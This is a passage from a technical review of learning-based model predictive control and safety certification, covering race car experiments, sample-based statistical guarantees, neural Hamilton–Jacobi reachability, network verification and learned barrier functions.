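The second experiment simulated a race car with seven state variables and noise in both its measurements and its inputs. SIT-LMPC stayed on the track for all 150 iterations and reached a lower lap time than ABC-LMPC, which frequently crashed about halfway through. The original learning MPC never completed more than five iterations without crashing, but it was not designed to handle noise. Zang and colleagues attribute ABC-LMPC's crashes mainly to the fact that it selects only the lowest-cost sample. When that sample passes close to the edge of the track,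 a little noise is enough to push the car off.

They then swapped individual components in the same simulation. Every version with CEM became infeasible, whichever model of the cost-to-go it used. With both CEM and MPPI, normalising flows gave better lap times than the earlier type of network. The adaptive penalty also improved ABC-LMPC, though it helped most with MPPI. These results support the explanation based on selection but do not isolate it, because replacing CEM with MPPI also changes how the search spreads its samples. Zang and colleagues name a second possible cause, the tendency of CEM to collapse onto one type of plan.

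In the final experiment, a one-fifth-scale off-road car drove around a grass track. The first lap, at 2 metres per second, took 52.13 seconds. SIT-LMPC raised the average speed to 3.5 metres per second and remained safe, despite an inaccurate model and imperfect position measurements. ABC-LMPC did not converge without crashing, and its lap time was longer.

These crashes are consistent with ABC-LMPC's clean record in its own tests. The best laps run along the edge of the track and at the limit of the tyres' grip, so a small error is more likely to matter there than in an open field with one obstacle. The comparison is limited because the developers of the competing method ran the baseline, and a baseline's results depend on how carefully someone tunes it. They also tried ABC-LMPC with several rounds of CEM, as in the original experiments, and saw no notable improvement. One of them, Ugo Rosolia,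 also co-wrote ABC-LMPC and the original learning MPC.

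## What a guarantee tested on random samples covers

Engineers often cannot prove that an estimated safe set or a learned controller is correct, so they test it on random cases. If it passes, they can state with confidence 1 − δ that at most a share ε of cases fail, where ε is called the violation probability. The test may by chance draw unusually easy cases and pass a controller that fails more often than ε, and δ limits the probability of this error.

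### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a controller fails in a share p of all cases. The probability that N independent random tests are all clean is (1 − p)ᴺ, and if p is above ε, this is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. An engineer who insists on N clean tests therefore accepts a controller worse than ε with probability at most δ if

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ

For ε = 1% and δ = one in a million, this gives N = 1,375. N does not depend on the number of state variables or the size of the neural network. For small ε, N is about ln(1/δ)/ε. Increasing confidence by reducing δ from one in a million to one in a trillion therefore only doubles the number of tests, while dividing ε by ten requires about ten times as many.

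The same rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a test has no failures. Each result for ABC-LMPC and SIT-LMPC comes from five rollouts. If none of them fails, the 95% upper limit is 45%, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. The limit is 14% for the surgical robot that tied all 20 knots in its final test, and 3% for 100 runs without a failure. ABC-LMPC had many iterations without a failure, but an engineer cannot simply pool them into one large test, because the controller changed after each one.

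### Tests with some failures

A single failure ruins a clean record, even if the controller is good enough. The general rule allows k failures in N tests:

(1 − ε)ᴺ + Nε(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻¹ + … + C(N, k)εᵏ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ ≤ δ

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tests out of N. The left side is the probability of at most k failures when the failure rate is exactly ε. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, applied this rule to safe sets computed by neural networks. They simulated 3,684,118 runs, which is the number of clean tests needed for ε = one in 100,000 and δ = 10⁻¹⁶. For one set, 731 runs failed. At the same confidence, the rule still certifies about 99.97% of that set as safe.

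Hoeffding's inequality is a common alternative. It bounds the probability that the observed pass rate differs from the true one by more than t:

probability ≤ 2 exp(−2Nt²)

*Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues, 2018) used it to test a neural network that imitates MPC. A run passed if the network's input stayed within a set tolerance of the exact controller's input at every step. Of 34,980 runs, 99.87% passed, which certified a pass rate of at least 99% with 99% confidence.

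Hoeffding's inequality does not account for how rare failures are, so it needs far more data than the exact rule. Applied to the same runs, the exact rule certifies a pass rate of about 99.8%. Certifying the original 99% would have taken only 459 runs if none failed, although a controller with this pass rate has only a 55% chance of passing all 459. With Hoeffding's inequality, the number of runs needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Certifying 99.9% at the same confidence takes about 2.6 million runs even if none fails, compared with 4,603 under the zero-failure rule. This may explain why a later project, described in *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023), struggled to meet the Hoeffding criterion at high probability levels although its controller worked well.

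Hertneck and colleagues' procedure adds runs if the test is inconclusive and retrains the network if it fails. The stated confidence strictly covers only one attempt, and each new attempt gives a bad controller another chance to pass by luck. This is harmless here because Hoeffding's inequality is loose. A controller with a true failure rate of 1% would fail about 350 of the 34,980 runs, and theirs failed about 45.

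*Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers* (Karg, Alamo and Lucia, 2019) replaces δ with δ/M to account for repeated attempts when M controllers are tested on the same random cases. It compares four networks steering a simulated kite that must stay at least 100 metres high. For ε = 2%, δ = one in a million and up to three failures, the test needed 1,388 runs, compared with 1,297 for a single controller by the same formula. The networks had learned from planners with different safety margins. The network trained with no margin broke the height limit in 728 runs. The one trained with a 4-metre margin broke it in three, the most allowed, so it passed.

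### Bounds fitted to the samples

These rules require the engineer to fix the controller or safe set before sampling the test cases. If the set is fitted around the starting states that succeeded, the data used to fit it will show no failures inside the set, however many other states in it would fail. Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, avoid this problem by fitting the set to one batch of simulated runs and counting failures in another.

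Scenario optimisation lets an engineer use the same samples for fitting and for the guarantee. The engineer chooses d numbers, such as the coefficients of a plane, to minimise an objective function while satisfying one constraint per sample. If this problem is convex and has a unique solution, at most d of the samples determine that solution, and removing any other sample leaves it unchanged.

If a new sample is added to the N already drawn and violates the fitted solution, it must be one of the samples that determine the solution for all N + 1. Each of the N + 1 samples is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability of a violation is at most d/(N + 1). This probability is an average over all possible sets of samples. The two-level version has the same form as the rule for k failures, with k = d − 1. Fitting three coefficients therefore requires as many samples as allowing two failures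 in a test of something fixed in advance.

O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, also give the bound for when the engineer discards r samples. The sum then runs up to r + d − 1, provided the engineer follows a particular procedure for discarding them. Other procedures can require an extra factor in the bound.

| Test | ε = 5%, δ = 1% | ε = 1%, δ = one in a million |
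|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure rule | 90 | 1,375 |
| Scenario bound, three coefficients | 165 | 1,905 |
| Hoeffding's inequality, no failures | 1,060 | 72,544 |

### Single states, whole runs and every state

What the guarantee covers depends on what counts as a case:

- A state-wise guarantee limits the share of single states that fail a check, for example whether the next state stays in the safe set.
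- A trajectory-wise guarantee limits the share of whole runs from random starting states that fail.
- A uniform guarantee holds for every state in a set.

Invariance must hold at every state in a set, so a guarantee that covers only most of the states does not imply it. Suppose an engineer estimates the safe set of the scalar example as |x| ≤ 5.005. Only 0.1% of these states lie beyond the true edge at 5, so a test of 1,375 uniformly drawn states finds no unsafe state about a quarter of the time. When that happens, the engineer correctly concludes that at most 1% of the set is unsafe. But if the cost is lower for large values of x, the planner makes its plans end at 5.005, and almost every run gets there. From 5.005, the state inevitably passes 10 within 38 steps, so nearly every run fails.

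A state-wise error rate would apply to the running system if the system visited states as often as the test drew them. Controllers rarely visit states this way, because operating near the limits of what is allowed often gives good performance. The kite, for instance, pulls hardest near its minimum height. Karg and colleagues trained networks on states drawn uniformly from the feasible region and measured a mean squared error of 0.0048 on new states drawn the same way. On states from the exact controller's runs, the error was 0.1642, or 34 times as large.

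The same limitation applies to the cost gap that Wang and colleagues must certify for their stability theorem. They divide the region of starting states into small pieces. In each piece, they fit a plane that lies above the cost of the network's corrected plan at 165 sampled states, and they bound the best possible cost from below using a relaxed version of the planning problem. As in the table, 165 samples for three coefficients give ε = 5% and δ = 1%, so the computed gap is valid, with 99% confidence, for at least 95% of the states in a given piece.

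The theorem allows no exceptions, so the certificate "does not by itself establish these closed-loop properties", as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Even a few exceptions could matter in every run, because a working controller brings the system close to the target and keeps it there. Bad states near the target may therefore affect the system far more often than their share of the region suggests.

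The confidence also applies to each piece separately. The algorithm examines up to 200 pieces, and at δ = 1% each, about two of 200 certificates could be wrong on average. Making all 200 hold together with 99% confidence would take 289 samples per piece instead of 165. This is feasible, but each piece could still contain exceptions of up to 5%.

A finite number of random tests cannot guarantee safety at every state in a set without a further assumption. A Lipschitz constant L for the safety margin can extend the result of each test to nearby states, because a margin above Lh at a tested state implies a positive margin at every state within a distance h. This guarantees safety across the whole set only if every state in it lies within h of a tested state, and the number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has a trillion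 points for six variables.

### Failure over time

Even when a per-step failure rate does apply to the running system, it accumulates. At 50 steps a second, an hour contains 180,000 steps. If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of failure and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 16%

If the steps are dependent, the chance can be anywhere from one in a million, if all the failures fall in the same runs, to 18%, if no run has more than one failure.

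Testing whole runs avoids this calculation, because ε then bounds the probability that a run fails. After 1,375 hour-long runs without a failure, the engineer can conclude that at most 1% of such runs contain a failure, with the same one-in-a-million δ as before and no assumption about how the steps depend on one another. The runs also visit the states that the controller actually reaches.

Testing hour-long runs instead of single steps does not save simulation time. Certifying the 16% hourly rate takes 77 clean hour-long runs, or about 13.9 million steps, while certifying the one-in-a-million rate per step takes 13.8 million clean steps.

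The guarantee normally covers only the period simulated in the test runs. Karg and Lucia, for example, check the limits over a fixed period. A run can end before a violation that is already unavoidable, as with the oversized terminal set |x| ≤ 5.1. Hertneck and colleagues avoid the time limit by simulating each run until it enters an invariant terminal set.

### When the test no longer applies

A longer task needs a new test because the chance of failure can grow with the length of the run. Karg and colleagues' kite runs last 60 seconds, and up to 2% of them may fail. If every further minute carried the same risk independently, the probability of failure during an hour's flight could reach 70%.

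The guarantee also requires the starting states to come from the distribution used in the test. Under a different distribution, the failure rate is at most cε if no group of starting states is more than c times as likely as in the test. Suppose an engineer tests the scalar system from starting states spread evenly over |x| ≤ 5, but the machine later always starts with |x| between 4.5 and 5. Those states are ten times as likely as in the test, so a certified failure rate of 1% only guarantees a rate of at most 10%. Every run will fail if the machine always starts in the 1% of states that fail.

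Karg and colleagues tried three other distributions for the kite's starting position, its aerodynamic efficiency and the average wind. In 1,388 runs with each distribution, the kite broke the height limit in one, one and three runs respectively, so the controller would have passed every time. These changes were fairly mild. For example, one angle originally started anywhere from 28° to 30°, and the normal distribution mostly kept it there. The result is reassuring for small errors in the assumed distribution but gives no bound for large ones.

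Any change to the controller also requires new tests, since a retrained network may fail in different places. These runs were all simulated, so the guarantees apply to the real machine only as far as the simulator is accurate.

### Conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction uses the same statistics to turn past prediction errors into a safety margin:

1. Fit a prediction model to one part of the data.
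2. Apply it to m held-out cases and give each a score, such as the distance between the predicted and the actual position.
3. Sort the scores and take the one with rank (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up, as the threshold q.
4. Allow for an error of up to q around each new prediction.

The held-out cases and the new case must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 ranks, so it exceeds q with probability at most α.

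With 99 held-out cases and α = 1%, q is the largest score. The 1% is an average over all the sets of 99 cases the engineer might have drawn. For about 37% of those sets, the true chance of exceeding q is above 1%, because 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37. An engineer who will use one threshold for years may prefer the two-level statement. If r held-out scores lie above q, the earlier rule with k = r gives the confidence, and for r = 0 this is the zero-failure rule.

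Lin and Bansal prove that this agreement is general. Finding q means choosing the smallest number g that is at least as large as all but r of the scores. This is a scenario problem with one coefficient and r discarded samples, and the scenario bound gives the two-level guarantee of conformal prediction. In the other direction, O'Sullivan and colleagues prove that conformal prediction with a suitable score yields the average bound d/(N + 1) for convex problems in which exactly d samples determine the solution. Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, extends this argument to problems with discarded samples.

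O'Sullivan and colleagues also object to Lin and Bansal's use of the scenario bound, because it requires the number of discarded samples to be fixed in advance and Lin and Bansal count the failures after running the test. The objection affects Lin and Bansal's derivation but not the guarantee for a safe set fixed beforehand, because the usual confidence limit for a binomial proportion uses the same formula and allows any number of failures. If the engineer compares many candidate sets on the same samples, δ has to be divided by the number of sets to keep the same overall confidence. With δ = 10⁻¹⁶ for each of a million sets, the chance that any of the guarantees is wrong would be at most 10⁻¹⁰.

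A predictive controller needs a margin for every step of its plan. Calafiore shows that the engineer can calibrate each step separately and add up the εs and the δs, even if the errors at different steps are related. For a ten-step plan with a total ε of 5% and δ of 1%, an equal split gives each step an ε of 0.5% and a δ of 0.1%, which requires 1,379 held-out runs if q is the largest score. Scoring each run by its largest error over the ten steps requires only 90 runs, but it gives every step the same margin unless the engineer first rescales the errors. Separate calibration can give a smaller margin to the early steps, where predictions are usually better.

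Successive steps of a single run are generally not exchangeable, so the held-out cases should come from separate runs. Using the margin q can also break exchangeability, because tightening the constraints by q makes the planner produce different plans. The machine then visits different states, where the prediction errors may be larger, so the engineer has to collect new runs with the tightened controller and check q against them.

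## Learned reachability values as safe sets

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes a safe set from the model, whereas random testing can only check a set that already exists. The method needs no recorded runs and works for nonlinear systems. It assigns each state a number that is positive if the state is safe. When a system has many state variables, engineers approximate this number with a neural network, and errors in the number become errors in the safe set.

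### The value and its equation

Let g(x) be the margin between state x and the nearest limit, such as a car's distance from the nearest obstacle, with negative values where x breaks a limit. The reachability value R(x, s) is the smallest margin over the next s seconds under the best possible control. Higher values of R are better, unlike those of the cost V. If R is positive, some control respects the limits throughout that time.

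In the scalar example the margin is 10 − |x|. Inside |x| ≤ 5 the controller can hold the state still, so R is simply the current margin. From a state x above 5, full braking is best, and the value over N steps is

5 − 1.2ᴺ(x − 5)

As with plans that lack a terminal set, a short horizon makes the positive region too large. The region is a true safe set only if a longer horizon would not shrink it.

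Many published tests use a horizon of about one second. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) simulates a drone that must avoid a floor and a ceiling for 1.2 seconds. The drone's maximum thrust varies between tests from 0 to 12, in units where gravity is 9.8. When the maximum is below 9.8, the drone cannot hold its height, so every state counted as safe still leads to a crash after the 1.2 seconds have passed.

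The value satisfies an equation that a computer can solve step by step from s = 0:

max{∂R/∂s − max_u ∇R·f(x, u), R − g(x)} = 0, with R(x, 0) = g(x)

Here f is the rate at which the state changes. The first term keeps the value constant along the best path until the margin reaches its lowest point, and the second keeps the value from exceeding the current margin. The equation also yields a controller, which applies the input that maximises ∇R·f, the rate at which R changes as the state moves.

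The classical method solves the equation on a grid. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) used 81 points per variable for two aircraft avoiding each other, a problem with three state variables, or about 531,000 points in total. Three cars moving on a flat surface have nine state variables, so a grid with the same spacing would need 1.5 × 10¹⁷ points, which take up 600 million gigabytes at four bytes each.

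### Training a network on the equation

DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, replaces the grid with a network. A common version writes the learned value as

R̂(x, s) = g(x) + s × (network output)

so that it is exact at s = 0. At each training step the computer draws about 65,000 random states and times, measures how far the left side of the equation is from zero (the residual), and adjusts the network to reduce it. Training starts with short horizons and lengthens them gradually.

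A small residual does not guarantee an accurate value. Suppose a car will reach a thin wall in s seconds. The wall extends 1 metre to each side of the centre line, and the car is y metres from that line and can move sideways at up to 1 metre per second. Its best clearance is |y| + s − 1, which satisfies the equation for this problem, ∂R/∂s = |∂R/∂y|. But the equation also holds for

max{|y| + s − 1, 3(s − |y|) − 1}

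except on three lines where the slope jumps, and this function is also correct at s = 0. On the centre line with half a second left, the car must hit the wall half a metre from its edge. The false solution gives it half a metre of clearance. A smooth network could round off each jump over a centimetre, and the average residual across a 4-metre road would stay below 0.01.

Jang and Xiao (2026) prove in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* that, without disturbances, any continuous function of bounded slope that has the correct values at s = 0 and satisfies the equation almost everywhere is at or above the true value. Any error in such a function is therefore an overestimate, which is the dangerous direction.

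#### Adding solutions from a planner

Feng and colleagues add a sampling planner as a second source of training values for the network. Starting from each of many random states, the planner tries 100 variations of its current plan, keeps the best, and repeats this ten times. The smallest margin along the final plan becomes a training value. Because the planner cannot do better than the best control, these values do not overstate safety, except for what may happen between its 0.02-second time steps. For longer horizons, the planner uses the learned value at the end of each plan, which can reintroduce the network's errors.

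The table shows how much of the state space each training method recovered as safe after a correction based on simulated runs. The target was a violation probability of at most 0.1%, with confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁶.

| System | State variables | Equation only | Planner's values only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone between floor and ceiling | 2, plus the thrust setting | 0% | 0% | 24.6% |
| Small racing car | 7 | 0% | 0% | 76.1% |
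| Quadrotor near a pillar | 13 | 71.3% | 43.0% | 93.7% |
| One variable driving 39 others | 40 | 38.2% | Not reported | 97.1% |

For the drone, the true share is 26.2%. The figures for the 40-variable system are shares of the true set. That system is easier than its size suggests, because the 39 driven variables do not affect one another and the true answer can be assembled from the solutions to small problems. The racing car needed more data than either of the larger systems. Feng and colleagues recovered nothing with 150,000 starting states for the planner, 53% with 210,000, and about 76% with 300,000.

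#### Penalising only the dangerous errors

Givens and colleagues change the training objective instead. A positive residual can make the learned value too high, but a negative one only makes it too low, so their method, Conservative DeepReach (ConDR), aims for a residual of −ε. Small training errors then still leave the residual negative. They prove that the exact solution of the shifted equation is never above the true value and at most εs below it. They also add a penalty to keep the network from rating every state as unsafe, as it did when they trained without the penalty.

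In a six-variable version of the aircraft problem, the share of unsafe states misclassified as safe fell from 1.2% with DeepReach to 0.06% with ConDR. The share of safe states misclassified as unsafe rose from 0.3% to 0.65%. Raising DeepReach's threshold until it misclassified equally few unsafe states gave a safe set almost the same size as ConDR's, so ConDR's boundary was no better on this problem.

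### From value error to set error

Suppose the learned value is never more than δ too high. (In this section δ is a margin, not a confidence parameter.) Then any state with R̂ above δ has

R ≥ R̂ − δ > 0

and is truly safe. Keeping only the states with learned value above δ therefore gives a subset of the true safe set. If the learned value can also be δ too low, the correction may discard any state whose true value is 2δ or less.

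How many states this removes depends on the slope of the value near the boundary. Take a car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared and is d metres from a wall, moving towards it at speed v. Its value is d − v²/10. With δ = 0.5 metres, the highest accepted speed changes as follows:

| Distance from the wall | True limit | Learned value exact | Learned value 0.5 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 14.1 m/s | 14.0 m/s | 13.8 m/s |
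| 1 m | 3.2 m/s | 2.2 m/s | None |

The same δ removes much more of the safe set close to the wall, where the value changes slowly with speed. Far from the wall, the boundary lies at high speed, where a small change in speed has a large effect on the value. The loss also compounds across state variables, so shrinking a nine-dimensional set by 5% in every direction removes 37% of its volume.

δ depends on the worst dangerous error, so it can be large even when the average error is low. If the network gives its highest value to a state from which the machine crashes, the corrected set is empty. In Feng and colleagues' drone test, training on the planner's values alone reduced the mean squared error from 7.81 to 0.41 but still recovered no safe volume. A mean squared error of 0.41 is a root-mean-square error of 0.64, while the drone is never more than 1.5 from the nearer of the floor and ceiling.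 Combining both methods reduced the mean squared error to 0.009 and recovered 94% of the true volume.

The residual can also provide a δ. If it is at most r at every state and time, R̂ exceeds the true value by at most rs. Givens and colleagues could only estimate r from 200,000 random points, so their estimate covers 99% of the region instead of all of it. In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) bound the residual over the whole region with an automated logic solver and retrain the network on any counterexamples the solver finds.

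Even with a correct δ, the corrected set may not work as a terminal set for MPC, because it may not be control invariant. Without a proof of invariance, the planner needs a backup controller, as in Wabersich and Zeilinger's scheme.

### Acting on the learned slope

A positive value means that a safe control exists, but the learned controller may not find it. The controller depends on the slope of R̂, which can be badly wrong even when R̂ is accurate. In the wall example, adding a ripple of 0.01 sin(500y) to the true value changes it by at most a centimetre but gives its slope the wrong sign at 44% of positions. A car half a metre to the right of the centre line with one second left should clear the wall by half a metre. With the rippled value, it moves to the nearest crest, less than 1.3 centimetres away, stays there and hits the wall.

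Subtracting δ from the learned value makes a safety filter intervene earlier, but it does not correct the direction in which the filter steers, because it leaves the slope unchanged.

Givens and colleagues' six-variable test suggests that this matters in practice. They started aircraft from states known to be safe and let the learned controller take over whenever R̂ fell to zero. Collisions occurred in 9.8% of runs with DeepReach and 7.8% with ConDR when the pursuer followed a learned worst-case strategy. ConDR's value was at or below the true one at 99.4% of states, so poor steering after the controller took over is a more likely cause of most of its collisions than late intervention.

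### Estimating δ from simulated runs

Lin and Bansal define δ to account for both kinds of error. It is the highest learned value at any state from which the learned controller fails, so every state with a higher learned value is safe under that controller. They estimate δ by running the controller from many random states. Because the number of runs is finite, the guarantee allows a small violation probability.

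In their test, three cars drive at constant speed and must stay at least 0.25 units apart. A threshold high enough to exclude every observed failure left 56% of the state space, with a violation probability of at most 0.001%. The set with 731 failed runs, described earlier, covers 81%, with a probability of at most 0.026%. Raising the threshold to exclude those failures would have removed nearly a third of the larger set, although only about one run in 5,000 failed.

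Feng and colleagues use the same procedure but do not state how many runs they simulated. By the zero-failure rule, their target would require about 36,800 runs without a failure. They also tested the racing car over a longer period, using the learned value to correct a controller that imitated a planner. In 30 runs of up to 25 seconds from states in the corrected set, the car never left the track. Without the correction, it left the track in every run, after 36 metres on average.

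#### Retraining on the controller's own results

When a few bad states force δ up, Lin and Bansal can retrain the network to predict the smallest margin that the learned controller actually reaches from each state. Errors that understate this margin count only a thousandth as much as errors that overstate it. Choosing a threshold for the retrained function, with a violation probability of at most 0.01%, gave the following safe shares of the state space:

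| System | State variables | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 9 | 78.2% | 80.0% |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 33.4% | 36.6% |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0% | 19% |

Much of the rocket's gain came from states whose paths leave the region used in training. The original values there were wrong, but they still ranked the states correctly, so the controller worked.

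The retrained function describes one fixed controller rather than approximating the best possible value, so its safe set still excludes states that only a better controller could save. The machine also needs the original network to steer, because the guarantee applies to that network's controller. Since training puts a low weight on conservative errors, the safe set can also exclude some states from which the controller would succeed.

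#### Reachability barrier networks

The same issue arises when a filter combines the learned value with another controller. In *Reachability Barrier Networks*, Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025) train a network with an extra input, γ, that sets how quickly the value may fall as the machine approaches a limit. A higher γ lets the other controller act more freely. They estimate δ for the three-car problem from 3 million runs of the learned controller alone.

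In the comparison, that controller never crashed from a state rated safe, even before the correction. When the filter mixed in a goal-seeking controller, 0.8% to 2.2% of runs started in a state rated safe and still crashed, with the highest rate at the highest γ. Subtracting δ reduced the share of these crashes to zero, but the share of runs from wrongly rejected states rose from zero to between 6.8% and 16%. The sampled guarantee does not strictly cover the filter because the calibration runs used a different controller.

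Kim and colleagues then tested the filter on three small wheeled robots for five minutes at each setting. Inside the region used for training, the robots collided 0, 0.2 and 0.8 times per minute with γ at 0, 0.5 and 1, compared with 7.4 times without a filter. They reached 12.6 goals per minute with γ at 0 and about 30 at the other two values. A motion-capture system supplied almost perfect position measurements, which most robots would not have.

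### Proving invariance with a network verifier

A verifier can replace random tests with a proof that covers every state. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, fix a controller and check two conditions on the set that the network rates as safe:

- every state in the set respects the limits, and
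- the controller takes every state in the set to another state in the set.

The learned value does not need to be accurate. If both conditions hold, the set and its controller can serve as the terminal set and terminal controller of MPC, with no time limit and no exceptions.

The check is possible because each neuron either passes on its input or outputs zero, so the whole network is a linear function for any given on–off pattern. A mixed-integer solver searches the patterns for a state that violates one of the conditions, ruling out large groups of patterns at once. If it finds no such state, the conditions are proved. The value network's 64 hidden neurons allow up to 1.8 × 10¹⁹ patterns. Yang and colleagues therefore train it so that neighbouring states tend to share a pattern.

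The solver returns only one counterexample at a time, so a faster search based on slopes first removes as many as it can:

1. Train the network on a discrete-time version of the reachability equation.
2. Search along the edge of the set for states that violate a condition, and retrain on them.
3. When the search finds no more, run the solver.
4. If the solver finds a counterexample, add it to the training data and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

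Retraining on counterexamples tends to shrink the set, sometimes until nothing is left. To counter this, Yang and colleagues train the network to include allowed states from which the controller enters the set in one step. Fink's method of growing a safe set outwards from the target uses the same principle.

The procedure succeeded on all nine tasks. The fixed controller respects the limits for 100 steps from some states, and the recovered share is the proportion of those states that the proved set contains. The time excludes initial training.

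| Task | State variables | Recovered share | Solver runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and speed | 2 | 94% | 1 | 29 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 96% | 1 | 35 s |
| Wheeled robot near an obstacle | 3 | 91% | 1 | 187 s |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 75% | 4 | 186 s |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 4 | 91% | 1 | 58 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 40% | 1 | 255 s |
| Point mass near an obstacle | 4 | 59% | 4 | 370 s |
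| Robot dog | 5 | 87% | 2 | 646 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 40% | 15 | 859 s |

These proofs have two limitations. The controller is fixed, so the table does not show how much of the largest safe set the controller can protect. In tasks with nonlinear motion or limits, the solver uses neural networks that approximate them, so the proof applies to the approximations. Extending it to the real machine would require a bound on the approximation error.

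Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, improved the search for counterexamples. Their program uses randomised decision trees to find whole regions that violate a condition, rather than following gradients to single states, and draws training states from those regions. They tuned and ran both methods on four of the nine tasks. For the robot arm, the average recovered share rose from 49% to 70% and the total time fell from about 8,000 to 1,700 seconds. For the pendulum and wheeled robot, the share rose by less than one percentage point. On the cart task, the new method was four times faster but recovered 45% instead of 46%, because its box-shaped regions fit curved boundaries poorly.

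They also obtained a proof for a small racing car with four state variables, where the older method ran out of time after 150 minutes. In five simulated runs with obstacles, a filter based on the proved set prevented all collisions, while the goal-following controller crashed every time. The fixed backup controller, which the proof was about, crashed in four runs when it drove alone. The proof covers only states inside the proved set and assumes that the free space beside the car stays constant. It does not cover the simulation's changing corridors and steering delay, or the braking that occurred when the predicted state left the set.

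Clement and colleagues then drove the real car past six obstacles on a previously unseen track without a collision. The largest system for which they proved a guarantee has six state variables, the same as Yang and colleagues'. The sampled guarantees extend to 13 state variables for the quadrotor and 40 for the loosely connected system.

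## Barrier functions learned with error

A controller that is only required to stay inside its safe set may run at full speed to the edge and brake at the last moment. A barrier function makes it slow down earlier, because the controller must limit how quickly the function's value falls as the system nears the edge. Engineers can use a learned reachability value as the barrier function or train a network directly on the barrier condition. Either way, the network's errors affect the control input at every time step.

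### The barrier condition

Let b(x) be a function that is non-negative exactly on a safe set. In discrete time, b satisfies the barrier condition at a state x if some allowed input u gives

b(f(x, u)) ≥ βb(x), with 0 ≤ β < 1

Inside the set, b must keep at least a fraction β of its current value after the step. Outside it, b is negative, so the same inequality makes the violation shrink to at most β times its size. A controller that can meet the condition both inside and outside the set therefore keeps the state in the set and returns it there after a disturbance.

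In the scalar example, take b = 5 − |x| and suppose the state is 4. The choice of β determines how hard the controller has to brake:

| β | Highest allowed next state | Highest allowed input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | −0.3 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | −0.7 |

In continuous time, many machines obey an equation of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, in which the input has a linear effect. The condition then limits the rate at which b falls, and a safety filter can choose the input closest to a proposed one, u_des:

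minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ∇b(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −a·b(x)

with a positive constant a. This is a quadratic programme, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, which computers solve quickly. In discrete time, b(f(x, u)) is usually not linear in u and the problem is harder.

Linear systems with convex safe sets are an exception. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) define b(x) as 1 minus the factor that scales the set so that its edge passes through x. In the scalar example, this gives 1 − |x|/5. If the set has flat sides, the filter is again a quadratic programme. For an electric motor, they solved this programme in advance for all states and stored the solution as 127 linear formulas. Finding and evaluating the right formula takes at most 28 microseconds, well within the motor's 150-microsecond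 time step.

### Forbidden states and missing inputs

A learned barrier function b̂ can be non-negative at forbidden states, as 10.5 − |x| is in the scalar example. Even if b̂ is non-negative only at allowed states, some of those states may have no input that satisfies the barrier condition.

The right network structure rules out the forbidden states. Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2026), in *VertexCBF*, write

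b̂(x) = (margin to the nearest limit) − r(x)

where r is a network output that cannot be negative. Every state with b̂ ≥ 0 then respects the limits. But r = 0 would give 10 − |x| in the scalar example, which is not a barrier function, so this structure does not make the set invariant.

The lack of a suitable input is harder to detect. Suppose a network learns b̂ = 5.1 − |x| and the filter uses β = 0.5. At x = 5.05, the state can no longer avoid passing 10, but full braking satisfies the condition and moves the state to 5.06. Full braking satisfies the condition there too, but it moves the state to 5.072, where no input does. About 2% of the states in the set where b̂ ≥ 0 are unsafe, but the condition fails at only 0.6% of the states in that set, so testing it at random states would underestimate how much of the set is unsafe.

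Derajić and colleagues reduce such errors by training the network on examples from a search as well as on the reachability equation. In continuous time, the rate of change of b is linear in the input, so some combination of extreme inputs always raises b fastest. The search therefore tries only sequences of extreme inputs. It gives a state too low a value if it discards the best sequence, and can give too high a value if the horizon is too short.

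The learned controller was tested on 15 systems by running it from random states. The table gives the percentage of states rated safe that led the controller to break a limit.

| System | State variables | Equation only | With examples from MPPI | With examples from extreme inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematic bicycle | 4 | 4.7% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Landing rocket | 7 | 76% | 56% | 1.2% |
| Underwater vehicle | 12 | 22% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
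| Quadrotor | 13 | 5.8% | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The share was at most 1.2% on all 15 systems with the paper's method, while the other two methods sometimes failed completely. The paper gives no formal bound on the remaining error.

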